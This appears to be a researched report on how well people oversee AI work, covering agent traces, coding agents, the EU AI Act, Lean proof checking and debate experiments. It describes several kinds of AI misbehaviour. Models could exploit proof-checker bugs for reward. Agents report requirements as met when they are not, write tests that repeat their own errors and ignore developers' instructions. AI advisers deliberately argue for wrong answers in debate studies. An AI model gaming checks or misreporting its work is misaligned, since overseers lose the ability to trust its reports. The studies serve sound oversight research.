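Human reviewers probably have the most to contribute where they can learn something the AI can't. In most of the experiments, the reviewer and the AI looked at the same material, so the reviewer could offer only a second opinion. A doctor who feels a lump in a patient's abdomen has a new fact, and the AI's diagnosis should change however accurate it usually is. The same goes for a nurse who knows that the patient hasn't been taking the tablets listed in the record.

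## AI agents and code: reading the steps or checking the request

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The person who set the task often knows things the agent doesn't, but usually sees the result only at the end. The obvious way to check the work is to read the *trace*, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. This is a process check, like comparing a trial's spreadsheet with the hospital's notes, but the agent wrote most of the trace itself.

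### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people check an agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web for its user. Its trace starts with a plan, then describes each action and the reason for it, summarises groups of actions and ends with the answer. Screenshots show the browser at each stage. Users can edit the plan beforehand and take over the browser at any time, and they must approve any irreversible action.

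In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten searches for tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve calculations about aquarium tickets.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they didn't follow up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Reading the trace could also mislead them. A participant who added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser showed two.

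### A sensible method with a guessed price

The aquarium task was to work out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save on four visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. A sensible plan is to add up one day's tickets, multiply by four and subtract the price of the passes.

Suppose, with invented prices, that an adult ticket costs $40, the two-year-old gets in free and the passes cost $250. The agent can't find the price for a five-year-old, so it guesses $20:

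$$4 \times (2 \times 40 + 20) - 250 = 150$$

If a child's ticket actually costs $28, the family would save $182. Every step in the trace looks reasonable and the arithmetic is correct, so a reader will catch the mistake only by asking where the $20 came from. In the study, the agent guessed the child's price in six of the 12 completed attempts. Only three people noticed, and none of them then found the right answer.

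Correcting the guess doesn't settle the matter, because the real aquarium charges different prices on different days and has separate prices for residents of Washington state. Here is the same calculation under other invented prices:

| Assumption | Four days of tickets | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's guess, child $20 | $400 | $150 |
| Listed prices, adult $40 and child $28 | $432 | $182 |
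| Weekend visits, adult $46 and child $32 | $496 | $246 |
| Washington residents, adult $32 and child $22 | $344 | $94 |

Only the first row contains an error. The other three correctly answer different questions, and the family knows which question it meant. Three participants noticed that prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation. Two noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington. For a similar task at the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed they lived in Washington, apparently because the two websites displayed their prices differently.

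A specification check would deal with this directly, by asking whether the agent's assumptions match what the family wanted.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short written justification with links to screenshots as citations. The third left out most of the process and listed the requirements for an answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions.

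Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with each kind of summary. The full trace was always available too. The paper gives percentages, and these are the counts that fit them:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
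| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

This ranking is only suggestive. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks for the flowchart may have been harder. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right answer for some tasks, which they had not planned when the study began.

Participants' written comments are better evidence because they explain how a flowchart could mislead them. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart shows that the agent looked up a child's price before multiplying, which is the right order, but not that it failed to find one. The list of requirements showed what the agent had been unable to find, but people took longer with the list, went back to the full trace more often,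 and sometimes complained that they had lost track of what the agent had done.

### Faster and more confident

The researchers then combined the most useful parts in a new interface. It kept the full trace, added requirements and assumptions, and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong.

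The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the measure that the meta-analysis of people and AI also used. The formula is

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages, $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations. The bracket corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the gap. For example, when people caught a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and there were apparently 13 such catches with each, so *g* is 0.97 × (−41/62), or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

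| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With 48 judgements per interface, the gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements. The paper's averages suggest that both came from participants rejecting fewer right answers with the new interface. Participants seem to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not improve sensitivity, and people who missed an error felt surer of themselves when using it.

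The intervals are very wide. The one for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Both calculations also treat one person's judgements as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The safest conclusion is that a better-organised trace did not produce a large, obvious improvement.

The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

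The second study used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the third used answers from GPT-5. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, which makes each answer safer to accept but gives reviewers less reason to stay alert. One participant in a study about checking these systems admitted to being able to "shut [their] brain off" with them.

### How developers check coding agents

Code should be easier to check, because a developer can run it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

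| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior set-up | Wrote standing instructions and listed files the agent must never delete | Agents sometimes ignored instructions |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail it needed |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs and stopped an agent that ran for too long | Correcting an agent midway often failed, so they started again |
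| Later review | Read the changes and ran tests | They hadn't written the code, and had to reread it after every fix |

The users talked most about reviewing the work afterward, and live monitoring was rare. This may be because they gave agents small tasks. When a task takes an agent hours, an early mistake can waste much more work.

Few of the developers read everything. One approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. A third read every line of a feature written in the programming language Go, found that the lines "looked legit", and released it, but was in a poor position to judge the code because this developer had not known Go a month earlier.

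Developers took shortcuts to save time. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Others skimmed, or felt reassured when two different agents agreed. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that if people could guarantee the tests captured what the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code again.

That position is reasonable, but it depends on the guarantee. The July and August 2025 interviews show what developers do and why, but not how many faults they miss.

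### When the tests repeat the mistake

A *test* runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, which somebody has to decide. Suppose a lender charges 2% for one-year loans and 8% for three-year loans, and under its contracts the two-year rate is the geometric mean of the two, which is 4%. A developer asks an agent to "fill in the missing rates". The agent takes the ordinary average and gets 5%. It then writes a test that expects 5%, and the code passes.

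Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests are not independent evidence when AI writes both the tests and the code. The developer then has to check both the code and whether the tests capture the request. On a standard benchmark, agents also tend to write longer changes than the reference solutions, so the developer has more to read.

Even when AI-written tests run and pass, they also seem to catch fewer faults than tests people write, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review named after the practice of accepting AI-written code largely unread. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, cite a 2025 experiment by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

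A second AI reviewer can catch some faults in code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug per function. The first used textbook bugs, such as mishandling leap years, and Claude found all five in every run. The later experiments used bugs that a reader can recognise only by knowing the rules of a particular field, and detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. One function used the wrong formula to estimate a rate between two known rates. In all five runs, Claude criticised how the data were sorted but accepted the formula.

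Using other reviewers didn't solve this. Four models from three families reviewed five such bugs in 100 runs, and the results again ranged from 0% to 100%. A model can't determine that 5% is wrong without seeing the lender's contract, however good it is at programming.

The experiments compared AI review with *scenarios*, which are examples of required behaviour that someone writes in advance and a computer can check automatically, such as "given 2% and 8%, the two-year rate is 4%". But the researchers wrote each scenario to target the exact bug they had planted. The results therefore show that a scenario can catch a bug it describes, but not whether a busy developer would have thought to write that scenario. The experiments also included no human reviewers for comparison.

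Human reviewers can miss serious problems in code that passes its tests. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports one case, involving 163 lines of AI-written code for managing permissions. The code passed its automatic checks and a developer approved it, but a structured review then raised two serious problems, including a list of permitted tools that left out five common ones. In another test, on five of the project's own files and documents, a single review found 57% of the defects, while a panel of three reviews with different assigned roles found 84%. These samples are too small to show how often approved code has such problems or how much a panel usually helps, but the panel result suggests that a second review with a different role is worth trying.

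More findings also give people more to sort through. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source program curl, said in February 2026 that the project had fixed over 100 problems found with AI tools. According to *Vibe Coding*, he added that such tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". His account is useful field evidence that AI review finds real faults, but it has no comparison group.

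Approving a plan has a similar weakness to approving tests. Reviewers can use it to correct a misunderstanding while that is still easy, since changing a plan is easier than changing code, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent carried the plan out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by He and co-authors in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent's work to the right degree.

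The most promising practice in this evidence is for someone who knows the purpose of the code to write a few concrete examples before the agent starts. To test this properly, researchers would randomly assign AI-written changes to automatic tests alone, to a human reader, or to a person who had written examples beforehand. They would plant slips in the code and misreadings of the request, then count the faults caught, the false alarms and the time taken. Human readers might do better on one kind of fault and examples on the other. The developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed have already shifted their attention towards design and intent, and this trial would show whether they are right to do so.

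### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of regulated products and systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside the rule.

The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

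- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

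None of this applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

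Article 14 of the EU AI Act is hard to apply to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that it naively assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse it. Stopping an agent may not undo an email it has sent or a payment it has made to a supplier. A company could have a person approve every action, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this would meet the letter of the law and defeat its purpose, since oversight means little unless the system asks for it at the right moments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring the type of oversight to be decided case by case, and finds that no existing software for controlling agents can enforce this as they run.

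The law also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Participants in the third study caught about half of the wrong answers. If that counts as effective, most interfaces would pass.

### Can a person review general-purpose AI at all?

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, think better interfaces won't fix the problems with human review. When an older AI tool with one narrow job scores how likely someone is to reoffend, they argue, an officer can add facts the tool never had. A general-purpose model instead writes the whole analysis, such as a summary of a case file. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. An officer who can do that didn't need the summary, so Relins and Birks think agencies can't fully have both the time savings and meaningful review.

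The agent studies give this some support. In the second study, participants guessed that doing a task by hand would take about seven and a half minutes on average, and they spent between six and a half and nine minutes reviewing the agent's answer. Checking saved little or no time, although thinking aloud slowed the participants down and their guesses may have been poor. In the third study, many participants simply did the task themselves.

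Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a separate argument about quantity. If $V$ items arrive and each needs $L$ hours of careful review, reviewers can keep up only while

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $C$ is the number of hours they have. Suppose a team has 150 hours a week and needs half an hour per item. It can review 300 items. If 900 arrive, each gets ten minutes or most get nothing. Hiring helps less than one might expect when the load grows every year. At 30% annual growth, a team that doubles in size gains only 2.6 years. Naito's remedy is to limit how much material enters review.

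*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users who approve one request after another stop reading the requests, and developers who no longer write code lose the skill they need to judge it.

These three arguments are persuasive about a reviewer who reads finished work, but they apply less well to other roles. Naito limits his argument to fields, such as patent applications, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check can establish that it is correct. A software company can decide how much code its agents produce and can check some of it automatically. In mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof, people can concentrate on whether it proves the right statement.

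A reviewer doesn't always need to redo the analysis to find a problem. Someone from Seattle who reads "assumes you are not a Washington resident" can see at once that the answer is wrong for them. The reviewer supplies a fact the agent lacked, a division of labour that Relins and Birks accept for narrow AI. But this works only if the list of assumptions includes the one that matters. The researchers wrote their lists by hand, and an agent won't report an assumption it hasn't identified.

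Another reply is to move oversight earlier. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that setting limits before an agent acts is compatible with Article 14, and that reviewing its actions afterwards may not be effective enough on its own. A developer who lists files an agent must never delete is already setting such limits. Doing so takes little time and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, but it protects only against problems that someone foresaw. This approach also leaves open whether the company that builds the agent or the one that uses it should set the limits.

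Mitchell and her co-authors also want to keep human review. They propose pauses at important decisions, shifts short enough to protect attention, and practice that keeps people's skills up. These are sensible ideas from research on older kinds of automation. But the new trace interface was sensible too, and it made people more confident without helping them catch more errors, so companies should test these measures with planted errors before relying on them.

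Relins and Birks want police forces to pause the use of general-purpose AI in operations until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in police work. Researchers could gather some of that evidence with a seeded test. They would give one group of officers AI summaries of old case files, some with an important fact missing, and ask a second group to work from the files alone. If the first group missed more of those facts, or took as long to reach the same decisions, the force would have little reason to use the summaries.

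## Computer-checked proofs: confirming that the right theorem was proved

Unlike a programmer's tests, a *proof checker* such as Lean covers every step, so nobody has to read a proof that it accepts. Someone still has to read the theorem, because the checker will also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

### How a proof checker works

A Lean proof is a long expression built from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small program, the *kernel*, checks each step and rejects any that Lean's fixed rules don't allow, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the AI that wrote the proof is. This makes it possible to check the Riemann proof. Its written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, about four times Landymore's figure, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

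The kernel is software too, and it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, because the week-old copy used had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

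Experts disagree about what to learn from this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), a specialist in a rival system doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura still recommends them, because it took two different bugs to fool both programs and the latest Nanoda no longer had its bug. His case has since become stronger. By October Lean came with four extra checkers (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that its method never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people rushed to use con-leche when the Riemann proof came out.

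Errors can also get in through the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an old bug that let Lean report success on proofs the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs credited to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent look for bugs in Lean without being asked, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit a bug without deliberately searching for one.

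Somebody also has to run the checker. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the blog Xena to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He recalls in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory, and that he refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Hidden assumptions are easier to find. If a file contains an axiom that assumes the theorem, anyone can "prove" the theorem by citing that axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones, so a reviewer can spot any others in seconds.

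### An empty proof of a true theorem

Definitions are harder to check than axioms. Consider the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Their last digits repeat every 60 places. Here is an invented attempt to state and prove in Lean that they repeat:

```
def Repeats (s : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ p : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, s (n + p) = s n

theorem last_digits_repeat :
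    Repeats (fun n => Nat.fib n % 10) :=
  ⟨0, fun n => rfl⟩
```

Under this definition, a sequence repeats if, for some number *p*, moving *p* places along always gives the same value. Although this looks right, every sequence meets the definition, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and moving zero places along always gives the same value. The proof on the last line chooses *p* = 0. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but we learn nothing about Fibonacci numbers from it. With the same definition, one could prove that the decimal digits of π repeat, which is false. Writing `∃ p > 0` fixes the problem.

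A real benchmark, CombiBench, contained a similar mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that assumed *N* was the smallest period of a sequence, but the problem's definition made every number a period, so no *N* could satisfy the assumption. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so an AI could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

Some mistakes are less dangerous because they make the statement false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and a working kernel will reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is harder to notice, and the only sign may be a suspiciously short proof. For one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, an AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version than he had intended, and people noticed the mistake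 only when they saw how trivial the proof was.

### How often the statement is wrong

The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, each written in English and in a formal language. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked them all and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. They found 16 problems that were impossible to prove as written and 169 that were easier than the original, 81 of them "excessively" so. The easier statements, which are the dangerous kind of mistake, were about ten times as common as the impossible ones.

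They also tested AI systems that translate problems from English into Lean, and compared an AI judge's verdicts on the translations with those of human Lean experts. These are the results for the test half of the original benchmark:

| Translator | Attempts allowed | Correct, according to AI judge | Correct, according to human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
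| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was too strict with one attempt per problem but far too lenient with 128, probably because it had many more chances to make a mistake. If a judge accepts 3% of bad translations and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128 bad translations. The experts looked only at the first translation that Lean could read, so the two columns don't compare exactly the same translations. But the result is a good reason not to let an AI keep resubmitting a statement until another AI approves it.

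These errors affected the final proofs. When Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina's translations with the best of their proof-writing models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% also matched the original competition problem closely enough to deserve credit.

Newer AI judges may do better, but the evidence is mixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems, many with known faults, and asked about six kinds of error in each. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. The flags could still help decide what an expert should read first. *Fyan* (2026) compares a more elaborate AI audit with a simple AI judge on 300 statements that experts had labelled. The two disagreed on 67 statements. By the experts' original labels, the simple judge was right on 45 of these, but after the labels were rechecked, it was right on only 24. At least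 21 labels must have changed, so the experts had apparently made quite a few mistakes.

None of this gives an error rate for important new theorems, which people examine much more closely than benchmark problems. The closest figure comes from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Xena reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of those cases (13%) the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

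### When the statement itself is long

A Lean expert can check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the formal statement, and its author has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it.

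This argument works for some mistakes. If a bad definition dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a bad definition let too many groups onto the list, the theorem would become easier to prove. A reviewer with little time should therefore look first for mistakes of the second kind.

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without matching the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the argument in its accompanying paper. They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Neither point casts doubt on a correctly stated theorem that Lean has checked, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the paper. But someone who wants to learn why the theorem is true will read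 the paper's argument, which Lean hasn't checked.

### What people did in three recent cases

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving points, must map some smaller closed subspace into itself. A subspace is like a line or plane through the origin, and a closed one contains all its limit points. An internal Claude model found an operator that doesn't do this. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

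Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from a small independent website, shows what checking such a statement involves. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files, ran three checkers and traced each term in the theorem back to Lean's standard library. These are some of the slips that could have mattered:

| Slip in the formal statement | What the counterexample would then show |
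| --- | --- |
| It allows any Banach space, a broader class than Hilbert spaces | A result that mathematicians already had in the 1980s |
| It allows a one-dimensional space | Nothing, since a line has no smaller subspace except the origin |
| It drops the word "closed" | Something false, so no valid proof could exist |

Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, an earlier formal version of the question, rules out the second slip by requiring at least two dimensions, while Anthropic's statement requires infinitely many. The auditors tested the third slip by deleting the condition, and Lean rejected the proof. They also removed a standard axiom to test whether one of the checkers would detect the change, and it did. Both were small tests of the checking process itself, using deliberately planted faults. Separately, the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of the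 construction for human readers.

People played a different role in the work on matrix multiplication. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in about *n*^(9/4) operations. Within weeks, Shpilka (2026) explained the method and wrote out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that no method can have an exponent below 9/4.

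Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians then noticed something in the paper that OpenAI had missed. One step showed that checking a list for duplicates takes more than a fixed number of operations per item. This also settled a question from the 1970s about Boolean circuits, which compute with simple yes-or-no gates. OpenAI's Lean code didn't cover general circuits, so the auditors at Go Check Yourself wrote and checked the missing link, as described in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). Lean had confirmed the step, but a proof checker can't identify other questions that the step answers.

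The third case involved two problems in computer science. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had long assumed that the exponents in the running times, 2 and 3, were essentially the best possible, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model proved the assumption wrong. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof, bringing the exponents down to 1.9992 and 2.9995. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) soon followed.

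The new 3SUM exponent would save under 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, so it hardly speeds up computation. Its theoretical importance is much greater, and so is the value of a proof that specialists understand well enough to improve and reuse. The case doesn't show that only people could have simplified the proof, because nobody compared their version with one from an AI given the same task.

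### Asking authors to explain their work

A person can now produce a correct theorem without understanding it. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalize a cousin's paper on financial mathematics, a subject he calls himself "quite clueless" about. After three weeks, which he spent mostly encouraging Claude to keep going, he had a finished proof of over 100,000 lines.

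Traytel is open about this, but conferences worry about authors who aren't. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* gives three reasons: there are too many submissions, more of them are mediocre, and some speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers. Authors may now submit at most five papers, under their own names, and STOC makes every submission public.

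Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author has to appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

Despite the limit of five, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, compared with the 1,200 to 1,600 it expected and the roughly 800 it received in each of the previous two years. There might have been more without the limit. Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, which seems manageable.

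Some researchers want employers to test understanding too. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty for hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

A live conversation is probably a better test than a video, because an author can't rehearse answers to unexpected questions the way they can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. The airport interviews similarly asked passengers about details that their stories implied. They are only indirect evidence, though, because those passengers were lying about their lives, not explaining a proof. Someone who understands a theorem may also give a poor talk because they are nervous or speaking a second language.

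STOC calls its rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. To test whether the videos work, it could recruit researchers to present both papers they had worked out themselves and papers that an AI had written for them in an unfamiliar field. Reviewers who didn't know which was which would watch a recorded talk, ask live questions or do both, then judge whether the speaker understood the work. STOC should count the speakers reviewers wrongly failed as well as those they wrongly passed.

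Even a perfect test of understanding would directly assess only the author. Hiring committees need that assessment, and it matters to conferences that want useful talks. It also provides some evidence about a proof that no computer has checked, because an author who understands the argument is more likely to have found its mistakes. A sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code. But once a checker has accepted a proof and experts have confirmed the statement, the author's confusion is no reason to doubt the theorem. Traytel couldn't defend his theorem in an oral examination, but his cousin could still rely on it, as long as someone who knows the field has read its statement.

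## Questioning AI models and judging their arguments

Proof checkers work only on claims that someone can state formally, which rules out most AI answers. When a model summarises a legal file or a year of company emails, it draws on material that its user may never have time to read. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods intended to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot evaluate unaided. In several of these methods, a person questions the AI, listens to a second AI argue against it, or asks it to report its own faults.

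### Three ways to hear a case

Suppose a judge has to say why the radio failed in a science-fiction story she hasn't read. She can answer that a storm broke it or that the pilot, Orla, disabled it. The second answer is correct.

In *consultancy*, the judge talks to one AI adviser that has read the story. The experimenter assigns it an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Suppose it has to argue for the storm. It quotes a line about the antenna snapping in the night, and software confirms that the line is in the story. The judge asks whether anyone went near the radio. The adviser quotes a passage in which the mechanic inspects it and blames the weather. Both quotations are genuine, but the judge never learns that Orla takes the radio's missing fuse out of her pocket a few pages later.

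In *debate*, a second AI argues that Orla did it and quotes the line about the fuse. The first AI replies that she could have found the fuse after the storm. The second then quotes a line in which she is holding it the evening before the storm. The judge reads the exchange and decides.

In *interactive debate*, the judge can also question the AIs. After the opening statements, she might ask both of them when Orla got the fuse, which would bring out the decisive line sooner.

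The hope behind debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Refuting the lie is easier in the example because one short quotation exposes the false answer and the judge can trust that the quotation is real.

### Early results with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested consultancy and debate on hard questions about stories. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and advisers. In both set-ups, the judges could question the advisers and chose when to stop. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the adviser.

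In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked 21 trained judges the same kind of question, but all the advisers were AI models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one.

| Advisers | Judges' accuracy, one adviser | Judges' accuracy, debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
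| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, most persuasive of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Judges in the later study who saw only the question and the two answers got 60% right.

Debate with GPT-4 probably didn't help judges because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. Judges were right 87% of the time when a lone GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. An opponent helps most when the adviser is good at deceiving people, so debate should become more useful as models get more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found this pattern with AI judges, whose accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as lone advisers became more persuasive.

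The judges' confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

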